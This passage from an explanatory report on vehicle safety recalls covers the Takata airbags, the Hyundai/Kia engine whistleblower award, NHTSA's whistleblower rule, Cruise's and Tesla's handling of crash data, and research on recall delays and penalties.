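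Repairs have been slow, partly because so many cars needed parts at once. In 2015 Takata was making hundreds of thousands of replacement inflators a month, some of which also used ammonium nitrate. NHTSA accepted that carmakers might have to recall some of the replacements later, because a new inflator was safer than an old one whose propellant had been deteriorating for years.

By January 2021 carmakers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of the 67 million inflators, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). In February 2026 CARFAX, which sells vehicle histories, counted more than 5 million American vehicles that still had defective Takata airbags. Later that year Dealership Guy, an industry news site, reported a count of more than 4.8 million. About 225,000 of these were Fiat Chrysler vehicles, and in February the company told their owners to stop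 driving them until a dealer had replaced the inflator.

Until recently, the recalls mostly covered inflators without a drying agent, the kind involved in all 28 deaths. Takata had added a drying agent to some later inflators, and these seemed safer. On November 20, 2026, Honda and Toyota announced recalls of about 1.6 million vehicles with these later inflators. Honda's recall covers 810,592 vehicles in 14 hot or humid states and territories. Neither company knew of a rupture in the vehicles it was recalling, but monitoring and computer models suggested that the propellant was beginning to deteriorate. Other carmakers are still testing their own inflators.

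Many of the remaining cars are old and have changed hands, so the manufacturer may not know who drives them. On December 1, 2026, Eric Green, the trustee of a compensation fund for Takata's victims, asked every state and territory to require the repair before an owner can renew a registration, pass a safety inspection or transfer the car. EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* did not name any state that had done so.

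## Hyundai and Kia engines and rewards for whistleblowers, 2015 to the present

Takata's engineers complained to their own managers about false test reports, and the managers let the practice go on. In December 2015 Congress gave employees like them a financial reason to go to NHTSA instead. The Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act lets the agency pay someone who reports a dangerous defect a share of the penalty it later collects from the company. The main test of the law so far concerns Hyundai and Kia engines that could seize on the road. Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer, gave NHTSA internal documents about the engines in 2016 and won a $24.3 million award five years later.

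### What the law offers

Under *49 USC 30172* (2020), any employee or contractor of a carmaker, parts supplier or dealership can qualify for a reward. The information must come from the person's own knowledge or analysis and be new to NHTSA. It must concern a defect, a breach of a safety standard or a reporting violation that is likely to create an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. If the information leads to an enforcement action with penalties above $1 million, NHTSA may pay the whistleblower between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects, or decide to pay nothing.

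An employee who wants an award must normally have tried to use the company's internal reporting system, if it has one that protects staff from retaliation. This requirement does not apply to employees who reasonably expect retaliation anyway, or who reasonably believe the company already knows about the problem or is investigating it. NHTSA can also waive the requirement for good cause.

The law forbids companies to fire or otherwise punish employees for reporting defects. According to NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program* page, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration investigates complaints of retaliation. NHTSA must generally keep a whistleblower's identity secret.

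Congress wanted people to come forward "as early as possible", according to *Senate Report 114-13*, but the award rules partly discourage this. An engineer whose early warning leads to a prompt recall may earn nothing, because a company that reports a defect on time owes no penalty for lateness. Waiting until the company has broken the rules could earn the engineer millions, but it is risky because NHTSA does not pay for facts that another whistleblower has already submitted.

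### How the engines failed

Hyundai began making the engine, a version of its "Theta II" design, in Alabama for the 2011 Sonata. Machining the crankshaft, the part that turns the pistons' motion into rotation, left metal debris, and the factory did not always remove it all from the oil passages. The debris could restrict the flow of oil to the bearings that join the crankshaft to the connecting rods. Without enough oil, a bearing overheated and wore down. The engine usually began to knock, and a warning light might come on. If the driver kept going, the bearing could fail and the engine could stall in traffic. In the worst cases, a broken rod punched through the engine block, and the leaking oil caught fire.

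NHTSA asked Hyundai about the Sonata in June 2015. Hyundai answered that the problem was one of quality, not safety, because drivers had plenty of warning and most took the car to a dealer. It offered to extend the warranty. NHTSA's staff were worried about stalls at high speed and said they would open an investigation unless Hyundai announced a recall. That September Hyundai recalled about half a million Sonatas from model years 2011 and 2012, and later extended the warranty on the 2013 and 2014 cars.

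Kia used engines from the same family. It later told NHTSA that it had looked into the problem when Hyundai announced its recall, found that its own assembly line followed different procedures and that claims were very low, and decided to take no action. On March 31, 2017, both companies announced further recalls. The recalls covered 1.2 million vehicles, including models the companies had originally said were unaffected, CBS News reported.

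### What Kim found

Kim joined Hyundai in 1991 and worked on engine testing and planning. In 2015 he moved to the Quality Strategy team in South Korea, which handled recall decisions, according to Taipei Times (2017). There he saw a report the team had written for management, which he said showed that Hyundai knew the engine problem was more serious than the 2015 recall suggested. By his account, the problem also affected other models and cars sold in South Korea, and was partly caused by the engine's design. Cleaning up one factory would not fix a design fault, so Hyundai would have had to repair every affected car at great cost.

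Hyundai denied this, and a court injunction it had obtained kept reporters from reading the report. In August 2016 Kim flew to Washington and gave NHTSA 250 pages on the engine and nine other alleged faults. He then took his concerns to South Korean regulators and news organizations.

Hyundai fired him that November, accusing him of leaking trade secrets to the media. It took him back after a South Korean government body ruled in his favor under the country's whistleblower laws, but filed a complaint disputing the ruling. In May 2017 South Korea ordered Hyundai and Kia to recall 240,000 vehicles over defects Kim had reported. The companies had resisted a voluntary recall, and this was the transport ministry's first compulsory order against them, according to Fortune's *Hyundai and Kia Will Recall 240,000 Vehicles After Whistleblower Complaint* (2017).

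### Whether he raised it inside Hyundai

Hyundai Motor America (2017), the company's US arm, told NHTSA that Kim had never mentioned the engine internally, and that Hyundai learned of his allegations from the Korean press in September 2016. It acknowledged that he had complained about other matters to his own team and to the personnel and audit departments. But it said he had combined these complaints with personal demands, including a transfer and the company's support for a friend convicted of stealing Hyundai's secrets. It also said that many of the pages he gave NHTSA seemed to be altered working drafts, with some content added and some deleted.

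NHTSA, however, found in its *Whistleblower Award Determination* that he had brought concerns to others at Hyundai and "was rebuffed". By then the agency had interviewed him several times and had Hyundai's denial on file, so its finding deserves more weight. But the agency gave this finding in a single sentence and did not specify which concerns he raised, so Hyundai could still be right that he had complained only about other defects.

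The answer may not have mattered for his award. If the report to management contained what Kim claimed, Hyundai already knew the facts, which is one of the exceptions to the internal reporting requirement. He may also have had no suitable channel for reporting internally. Hyundai's American company set up a safety hotline in September 2016, a month after his trip to Washington. When NHTSA asked what employees outside the United States could use, the company described no equivalent at headquarters.

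### Did NHTSA need him?

Hyundai argued that Kim's allegations contained nothing new, and the dates partly support that claim. NHTSA had raised concerns about the Sonata's engines more than a year before he came forward. In January 2016 its staff also noticed rising complaints about the Santa Fe Sport, one of the models Hyundai recalled in 2017. The agency might have obtained the second round of recalls without him.

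Owners' complaints could not give NHTSA evidence of what the companies had known. In its determination, NHTSA credits Kim with explaining how the Quality Strategy team worked, which helped the agency understand decisions at both Hyundai and Kia. His information also helped it disprove Kia's explanation for not recalling cars earlier. In May 2017, partly because of his information, NHTSA opened investigations into whether the recalls had been late and too small. The agency had a reason to be generous about its first award winner, since it wanted others to come forward, but these contributions are specific and an outsider could hardly have made them.

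Hyundai also said that NHTSA's staff had helped decide the limits of the 2015 recall and knew the reasons for them. This defense is weak if, as NHTSA later asserted, Hyundai had given the agency inaccurate information about the defect, because the staff would have relied on that information when they helped decide the limits.

The case also exposed a gap in an earlier reform. In August 2014, under the consent order that followed its late recall over brake corrosion, Hyundai had given its American company the final say over US recalls and agreed to monthly meetings with NHTSA. But the American company had no direct access to information about the engine's design, testing or manufacture, and relied on the Korean parent and the factories for it.

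### The settlements and the award

In November 2020 Hyundai and Kia signed separate consent orders with penalties totaling $210 million, less than half of which they paid to the government in cash. NHTSA said the companies had recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and had reported some information inaccurately. Both companies disagreed, and Kia said it had settled to avoid a long legal fight.

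| | Hyundai | Kia | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash paid to the government | $54 million | $27 million | $81 million |
| Required spending on safety work | $40 million | $16 million | $56 million |
| Deferred, payable only after further violations | $46 million | $27 million | $73 million |
| Total | $140 million | $70 million | $210 million |

The orders were also intended to give the American safety staff the information they had lacked. Each company had to have a chief safety officer in the United States who could order a recall without the Korean parent's approval, see complaints and claims from around the world, and ask the parent's engineers for help. The officers also had to meet regularly with company lawyers to review new lawsuits. According to NHTSA, Kia also promised to withhold estimates of a recall's cost from its safety officer until the officer had decided whether a recall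 was necessary. This is meant to keep the decision free of the kind of cost reasoning that GM's engineers applied to the ignition switch in 2005.

Hyundai had to review its internal reporting program and let employees in both countries report hazards anonymously and without retaliation. An outside auditor at each company reported directly to NHTSA, whereas GM's monitor had reported to GM and the prosecutors.

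In November 2021, NHTSA announced that Kim would receive the maximum award, 30 percent of the $81 million in cash. This was about 12 percent of the $210 million reported in headlines. Kim had asked for $41.1 million, which was 30 percent of the cash and the required safety spending combined. NHTSA refused to include the safety spending because the companies were to spend that money on themselves and the government had not collected it. The agency promised him 30 percent of any of that money the companies failed to spend and had to hand over.

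### The 2024 rule

Morgan Lewis' *NHTSA Promulgates Final Rule on Whistleblower Program* (2025) notes that Congress had given NHTSA 18 months to write detailed regulations. That deadline passed in June 2017. NHTSA proposed a rule in April 2023 and published the final version on December 17, 2024, about seven and a half years late. It then put off enforcement until March 20, 2025, so that the new administration's appointees could review the rule, according to Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA Adopts Final Rule to Formalize its Whistleblower Program* (2025). NHTSA still paid Kim during the delay, because the law allowed awards before the rule existed.

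The rule, set out in eCFR's *Whistleblower Program* (2024), mostly added procedure. Whistleblowers must use an official form and swear that their information is true to the best of their knowledge. They can stay anonymous by submitting the form through a lawyer, but must identify themselves before NHTSA pays them. After collecting a large enough penalty, NHTSA posts a notice on its website, and whistleblowers have 90 days to claim a share. The rule also makes clear that former employees qualify.

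Some of the definitions affect who could have collected a reward in the earlier cases. NHTSA does not reward information learned solely through confidential communications between lawyer and client, which would probably rule out much of what GM's lawyers knew about the ignition switch. It also does not pay people who deliberately cause a violation, unless the company directed them to, so a junior engineer at Takata whose boss told him to falsify a report might still qualify.

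Whistleblowers' lawyers and carmakers both objected to parts of the proposal, according to the Federal Register (2024). The lawyers wanted looser internal reporting requirements and less freedom for NHTSA to refuse an award. Carmakers and their trade groups wanted stricter reporting requirements with fewer exceptions. A company can often fix a fault sooner if it hears about it before the regulator does, but requiring employees to report misconduct first to the managers responsible gives those managers time to find out who is complaining.

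Kohn, Kohn, and Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, also argued that NHTSA should count money that companies spend on safety work under a settlement when calculating awards, because the agency could otherwise shrink an award by how it structured the penalty. NHTSA replied that such spending helps companies obey the law in future. Both points are fair. In Kim's case, the $56 million for safety work may have made cars safer but also reduced his award.

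The firm also argued, unsuccessfully, that NHTSA should count money that companies pay to victims. The agency counts only penalties that the government collects under the vehicle safety law. Prosecutors charged Toyota and Takata with wire fraud, which falls under a different law, so those companies' billion-dollar settlements would probably have earned a whistleblower nothing from this program.

### Results so far

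NHTSA's public list of awards contains only Kim's. The list may be out of date, because NHTSA still says on the same page that whistleblowers need no particular form, which the 2024 rule changed. The page doesn't give the number of tips. In the final rule, NHTSA said it had worked with "numerous whistleblowers" since 2015, but didn't say how many there were or what came of their reports. One known award in more than a decade is too little evidence to tell whether the program speeds up recalls.

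The prospect of a reward does seem to have influenced Kim. He learned about the American law in a training course Hyundai provided, according to NDTV's *Hyundai Whistleblower, $24 Million In Hand, Plans To Help Others Speak Up* (2021). He said the compensation he expected "outweighed the sacrifice I had to make in South Korea", which included his job and his ties with old colleagues. He said this after winning, when the gamble looked better than it had in 2016. He also complained that people who had tried to cover up recalls were still executives in the Hyundai group.

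A reward is most useful to someone who recognizes a hazard and finds that the company won't act. Bob Schubert at Takata was in that position in 2005, as were the GM staff who knew by the spring of 2012 why the airbags were failing. NHTSA fined GM $35 million over its delay, so under the present law one of them could have earned as much as $10.5 million. Internal programs such as GM's Speak Up for Safety can't help such people much if the managers who receive the report are causing the delay.

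A reward would have achieved far less at GM for most of the decade before 2012, because its engineers did not realize that the loose key could disable the airbags and so could not have reported the danger. Kim worked in the team that gathered Hyundai's information about defects, which few employees of a large carmaker see, and he had the training to understand it.

NHTSA must also understand a tip and act on it, which it failed to do with the state trooper's report on the Cobalt in 2007. Kim brought documents, explained them in person and kept helping for years, but NHTSA still took nine months to open its investigations.

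## Driverless cars and driver assistance: withheld crash information, 2023–2026

Kim Gwang-ho carried 250 pages to Washington because NHTSA had no access to what Hyundai's engineers knew. Cars that wholly or partly drive themselves produce another kind of inside evidence, because they record their own crashes with cameras and other sensors and can send the recordings to the company within minutes. The company may then know more about a crash than the police, the victims or the regulator. After a crash in San Francisco in 2023, the driverless taxi company Cruise left the worst part out of its reports to NHTSA. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, Tesla failed to produce data that the car had sent to the company.

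### The standing order on crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving systems. "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged. An automated driving system, such as the one in a Cruise taxi, does all the driving in at least some conditions. NHTSA says that before the order, its sources of timely crash notices were limited and varied by manufacturer.

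NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current reporting rules. A company must report a crash if its automated driving or driver-assistance system was on at any point from 30 seconds beforehand until the crash ended, and the crash killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. For automated driving systems, a crash also counts if any vehicle had to be towed. The company must report within five calendar days of receiving notice of the crash. Companies with automated driving systems must also send monthly reports on lesser crashes, such as those that cause more than $1,000 of damage.

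Under the order, a news story, a lawsuit or a message from the car counts as "notice", even if the company has not checked the facts. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Before June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update on the tenth day. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes a five-day deadline that NHTSA had introduced for less serious crashes. The 2025 amendment gave companies five days to report either kind of crash and dropped the tenth-day update. It also stopped requiring reports of driver assistance crashes that led only to a tow. Companies must still update a report the following month if they learn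 something materially new. NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the changes would let companies "spend less time on unnecessary process while still advancing safety", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

More time may make first reports more accurate. But the cars in a driverless fleet usually run the same software, so a dangerous error in one can recur in the others while NHTSA waits for the report. The order also still relies on the company to describe the crash in a written narrative, and the company can ask NHTSA to keep parts of it from the public.

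### The San Francisco crash

GM owned about 79 percent of Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the light, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked, ran over the woman and stopped. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, so the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

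The software could have moved the car as far as 100 feet. Luu, who published detailed notes on the later investigation, explains that the car stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg. The wheels were turning at different speeds, and the software interpreted the difference as a failed sensor.

The fullest account of what Cruise did next is a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) filed the findings with the California Public Utilities Commission. The car produced three recordings. The first lasted three seconds. The second lasted 14 seconds, reached Cruise within minutes and ended before the dragging. The third lasted 45 seconds, used nine cameras and showed the whole crash, but Cruise could download it only after taking the car back to its building. Police let Cruise take the car instead of impounding it, and in return Cruise gave them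 the 14-second clip. The firm found no conclusive evidence that Cruise's employees knew of the dragging that night.

Other evidence existed but was easy to miss. A Cruise contractor photographed a trail of blood that began two or three car lengths behind the stopped car. A Cruise engineer later pointed out that people could work out what had happened by comparing the early clip with bystanders' videos showing where the car stopped.

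### What Cruise knew by morning

More than 200 employees joined an online "war room" that night and the next day. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. One vice president wrote, "We are under siege," and senior staff became preoccupied with correcting the stories.

At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, told the group that the car had stopped, then driven forward another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the woman had been underneath it, and Wood replied, "I believe so." More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where staff discussed the dragging. The full video reached the war room at 6:28, and the company's senior leaders discussed the dragging at 6:45.

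The leaders decided not to change Cruise's public statement. Its press staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had come "to a complete stop immediately after impacting" the woman, and showed them a video that ended at the impact. The people who drafted that sentence overnight had believed it, but by morning senior communications staff knew it was false. Aaron McLear, who ran communications, argued that Cruise had no obligation to share anything with the press. That may be true of the video, but it doesn't excuse giving reporters a false account that hid the hazard from the public.

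That day, Cruise's engineers also asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and the chief operating officer decided against it. Vogt called the crash an "edge case", an extremely rare event. His view had some basis, since this was Cruise's first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. But the car's response after the impact was a software fault that could happen again, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its driving systems a month later to correct it.

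### What regulators saw and heard

Cruise planned to show officials the full video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. Before the meeting with NHTSA, Alicia Fenrick, a deputy general counsel, called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes. The team prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked about it.

At 10:30 a.m. Wood played the video from his home over a poor internet connection. The video froze and went blank, and at one point he paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. During a discussion of the rescue, either Wood or a NHTSA official remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. Nobody from Cruise said, then or at any other point in the meeting, that the car had done this and dragged the pedestrian. Andrew Rubenstein, a Cruise lawyer, wrote to a colleague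 afterward that the video had cut out before the car moved again. He expected NHTSA to have questions once it received the complete version.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. An hour later it filed the written report, which left out the dragging even though the form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal who wrote the report did not know about the dragging, but he sent the draft for approval to Fenrick and Rubenstein, who did. Before filing, Cruise softened "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

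For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the crash or the woman's condition. One said no, referring only to her condition, and the paralegal filed the same account again. Cruise finally included the dragging in a report on November 3, after GM urged it to. Rubenstein had thought this unnecessary because a recall notice would soon cover it.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licensed Cruise's cars, met the company an hour after NHTSA did. The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff at the meeting say Wood played the full version, with interruptions, but one remembers it as the DMV does. A search of Wood's computer could not establish which version was played. According to one secondhand account, a Cruise employee who attended said afterward something like "we dodged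 a bullet". The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24.

Later on October 3, officials from San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department watched the video without interruption. They noticed the car moving again, asked for several replays and questioned Cruise's staff, who answered their questions. The plan could therefore work if the video played properly, but it left officials to discover the most serious fact themselves.

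Cruise was hardly more direct when it wrote to the Public Utilities Commission on October 19. It said the car had pulled out of its lane to try "to achieve a minimal risk condition", an industry term for a controlled, safe stop. It enclosed the full video, but its written answer did not mention that a woman was under the car.

### Did Cruise mean to mislead NHTSA?

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, and it blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward government. Its best argument is that people trying to hide the dragging from NHTSA would hardly have sent the agency a video of it that afternoon. That argument is weaker for the DMV, which did not receive the full recording until October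 13.

The company under investigation chose and paid the investigators, as in the Valukas inquiry at GM. They did not interview any regulators, so their account of the disputed meetings came mainly from Cruise's staff and records. Valukas's firm, Jenner & Block, represented Cruise when it filed the report.

Luu argues that the conduct the report condemns is normal in the technology industry, and probably more open than that of most large technology companies. That may help explain why Cruise's staff thought a video was enough, but it is a poor defense because the company's regulator had specifically asked for a written account.

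Cruise settled with NHTSA in September 2024. Under the consent order, it paid $1.5 million and agreed to two years of supervision. It had to report every 90 days on where its cars had driven, major software changes, known traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety. Cruise had already reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four of them. NHTSA acknowledged in the order that it had received the full video before the first written report.

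Two months later, Cruise entered a deferred prosecution agreement with federal prosecutors and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. The agreement lasts three years and requires a safety compliance program and annual reports to prosecutors.

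The admission conflicts with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion and, as at GM, is the better evidence. But a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, and the prosecutors' announcement describes an omission without identifying anyone who planned it. The written reports are still harder to excuse than the meeting, because a bad internet connection can explain why NHTSA missed part of a video but not why two reports left out something the company's lawyers had discussed that morning.

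### The missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car passed a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to the Chinese technology news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (快科技, 2026).

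Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. Their lawyers wanted the "collision snapshot", a file containing video and other sensor data from just before the crash. Electrek (2025), a news site that covers electric cars, reported from the trial transcript that the car sent this file to Tesla within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* notes that Autopilot computers at the time routinely uploaded crash data and marked the local copy for deletion. The deletion in the car is therefore weak evidence for Electrek's accusation that Tesla engaged in years of deception. It is harder to explain why Tesla did not hand over the copy it had received.

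The police had also tried to get the data. An investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service center, where a technician copied some files onto a thumb drive. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data at the time of the inspection. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, testified that switching on the computer puts the snapshot at risk because it starts automatic processes, including software updates. A deleted file can often be recovered until the computer writes new data over it.

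The plaintiffs' team avoided that danger by working from a forensic copy of the computer's memory. They brought in a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. He flew to Miami, opened the copy on his laptop and within minutes found the missing data and evidence that the car had sent the snapshot to Tesla. "For any reasonable person, it was obvious the data was there," he told The Washington Post (reprinted in The Spokesman-Review). He did not testify, so Moore presented the recovery to the jury.

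The engineer Philip Koopman, who was not involved in the case, said in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that when a Tesla crashes, "it phones home" and sends data such as whether Autopilot was on. An expert who knows this can ask for the upload even if the car's own copy is gone, but an ordinary owner or police officer may not know that it exists.

The plaintiffs' expert told jurors that Tesla had deleted the car's data (Bolado, 2025, *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car*). According to *Tesla denied having fatal crash data until a hacker found it*, which cites the Post, someone at the company probably took "affirmative action to delete" the copy on Tesla's servers. This more serious allegation is an inference about an unnamed person, not a court finding. Joel Smith, a lawyer for Tesla, told the Post that the company had been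 clumsy with the data but had done nothing improper.

If Smith is right, Tesla could not find its own record of a fatal crash until its opponents proved the record existed. That would be less blameworthy than hiding the record, but still a serious weakness, because the regulator relies on Tesla for crash reports.

The data mattered to the argument about Autopilot's design. According to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* (2026), the car correctly detected that it was leaving the area where it could drive, but it neither warned McGee nor braked. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the system's control of speed.

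### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation for Tesla's share, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The jurors heard about the missing data, but their verdict concerned Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings about it. They made no separate finding that Tesla had concealed evidence.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. That July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the award, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that would reduce them to about $129 million. The states argued that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation.

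Tesla has since settled other cases before trial. One concerned a Model S that hit a parked fire truck in California in 2023 while on Autopilot, killing the driver. The judge, Vince Chhabria, had dismissed a claim that Tesla concealed information but allowed one that it misrepresented what Autopilot could do, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The terms are confidential, and without a trial the public is less likely to learn what the car recorded, much as confidential settlements once hid Firestone's tire failures from the public.

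### Tesla's late reports, and Waymo

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's reports under the standing order. The agency had found numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Opening the inquiry was not a finding that Tesla had broken the order or delayed the reports on purpose.

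Much depends on when Tesla had notice. Tesla's explanation is plausible because an automatic upload can sit on a server without any employee looking at it. But under the order, notice can come from any internal source, including vehicle reports, so a company has little room to argue that it did not know about data its own cars had sent.

A company can also have a safety problem without concealing anything. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, were still illegally passing stopped school buses after Waymo had updated their software. NHTSA questioned Waymo about the fix, and the company announced a recall that December. A repair can fail because engineers misunderstood the problem or tested the new software badly, even if they hid nothing. The district also had video from cameras on its own buses, so it could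 show that the cars were still failing to stop without Waymo's recordings.

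## How often recalls are delayed, and whether penalties deter delay

Outsiders can seldom check on a carmaker the way the Austin school district could check on Waymo. A plaintiff's expert discovered GM's redesigned switch by taking two switches apart. Such cases are famous because someone exposed them, so they can't show how common concealment is.

The public record can't show how often carmakers hide defects, because it leaves out those that were never caught. The famous cases can also make the industry look worse than it is, because reporters and prosecutors concentrate on the worst conduct rather than on ordinary recalls. Researchers have tried to get a fairer picture by studying hundreds or thousands of recalls at once.

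### How long recalls take

In *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (2017), Eilert and colleagues studied the time between the start of a NHTSA investigation and the recall. Carmakers took longer when the problem was more severe, and investors punished slow recalls. A severe problem may also be harder to diagnose or more expensive to repair, so the longer delays don't necessarily show that carmakers were stalling.

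This measure leaves out everything that happens before NHTSA opens an investigation. It would have no starting date for GM's ignition switch, because the agency decided in 2007 not to investigate. It also counts the regulator's delays against the carmaker. *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior* (Bromiley and Marcus, 1989) reports that government auditors in the 1980s found NHTSA had let some cases drag on for up to seven years.

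In *The Recall Decision Exposed*, Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) coded the written accounts that 27 carmakers filed for 2,120 recalls between 2009 and 2018. They measured delay from an earlier point, the date a company became aware of a defect, to the date it decided on a recall. A senior official in NHTSA's recall division told them that the agency did not have this information in a form it could analyze.

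These data have a weakness because the companies supply the dates. A carmaker that leaves out an early warning will look quicker to act than one that lists every field report. Ford's 1978 notice on the Pinto gave no date for when Ford first learned of the problem.

Most earlier studies also looked only at investigations that ended in a recall. Damavandi and Astvansh (2024), in *Unveiling Regulatory Operations*, collected records of 628 investigations that NHTSA opened between January 2009 and May 2021 and 577 that it closed, including those that led to no recall. Researchers can now study why some investigations lead to a recall and others don't. But the records exclude any defect that NHTSA never investigated, and the agency has to be selective. Its staff score complaints from 1 to 5, according to how much harm the fault could do and whether a driver would notice it in time. A score of 5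 is enough to open a preliminary investigation, while lower scores need more evidence.

A long delay does not prove concealment. A rare fault may take years to appear a second time, and the cracks in Firestone's tires took about three years to cause many failures. Companies often anticipate a recall months or years before announcing it, according to Gao, Xie and colleagues, who studied carmakers' advertising before recalls. They may spend that time testing honestly or putting off an expense. In the GM and Toyota cases, investigators could tell the difference because they had emails and interviews as well as dates.

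### Recalls that come in clusters

In *Hiding in the Herd*, Mukherjee and colleagues looked for delay in the timing of recall announcements across the industry. They analyzed 3,117 car recalls over 48 years with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. If carmakers announced recalls independently, one company's recall would not help predict when the next would come.

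Of the recalls, 73 percent fell into clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days, with between seven and eight recalls after the first. The stock market penalty for the first recall in a cluster was as much as 67 percent larger than the penalty for later ones. This advantage for later recalls shrank as time passed after the first, and the penalty for the first recall grew with the time since the last cluster.

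The pattern gives companies a reason to wait for a competitor to go first, but it doesn't show that they do so deliberately. Roddel (2021), announcing the study for the University of Notre Dame, acknowledged that the timing might be unconscious. Recalls might also cluster because several carmakers bought the same faulty part, as they did from Takata, or because one company's recall prompted others to check their own cars. A company waiting for a cluster would normally delay by weeks. That could break the five-day rule and leave people in danger, but it is a much smaller problem than the delays at GM or Takata.

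### When waiting pays

Mao, Dong and Lee's economic model in *Before It's Too Late* suggests other reasons to delay a recall. In the model, a manufacturer that cares only about profit decides how hard to investigate a possible defect and when to recall the product. The company is more likely to consider delay if it notices the defect early, if publicity would hurt sales badly, and if the product earns a lot compared with the cost of recalling it. Such a company also investigates less, and even less when the defect is more likely to lead to a recall. The researchers found support for these predictions in car industry data.

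If this is right, failure to recognise a hazard is sometimes partly a choice. A manager who never decides to hide anything may still give an investigator too few staff to find an unwelcome answer. GM's investigator had to ask for more electrical engineers in 2012, although that alone doesn't show that anyone deliberately understaffed the inquiry.

*Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* compares the United States, where NHTSA announces its investigations while they are in progress, with Britain, where the regulator does not. In the study's model, a manufacturer can have an incentive to hide a defect under either policy.

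Some economists have argued that investors provide enough discipline by selling a company's shares when it announces a recall. Bromiley and Marcus tested this on 91 major recalls by American carmakers from four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983. They excluded recalls that the Wall Street Journal had foreshadowed. Over the day of the announcement and the day before, the share price fell by an average of 0.64 percent relative to its normal performance. About a week later it rebounded by more than that.

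The fall in share prices was statistically significant only in 1977 and 1978, when NHTSA was enforcing the law vigorously. Those years also included the Pinto scandal and Chrysler's slide toward bankruptcy, so enforcement may not fully explain it. In about 40 percent of cases, the share price did better than normal. A Ford financial officer said that the company's shares had fallen on the day of an acquittal in a Pinto trial and risen after it announced a quarterly loss.

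This is compatible with Eilert's finding that investors punish delay, because a manager who sees only a few recalls may not notice an effect that appears in the average of many.

### The maximum penalty

Congress has repeatedly raised the maximum penalty NHTSA can collect for a related series of violations. The limit was $17.35 million from December 2012 and $35 million from October 2013, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Maximum Civil Penalties on the Rise* (2012). GM paid the full $35 million in 2014.

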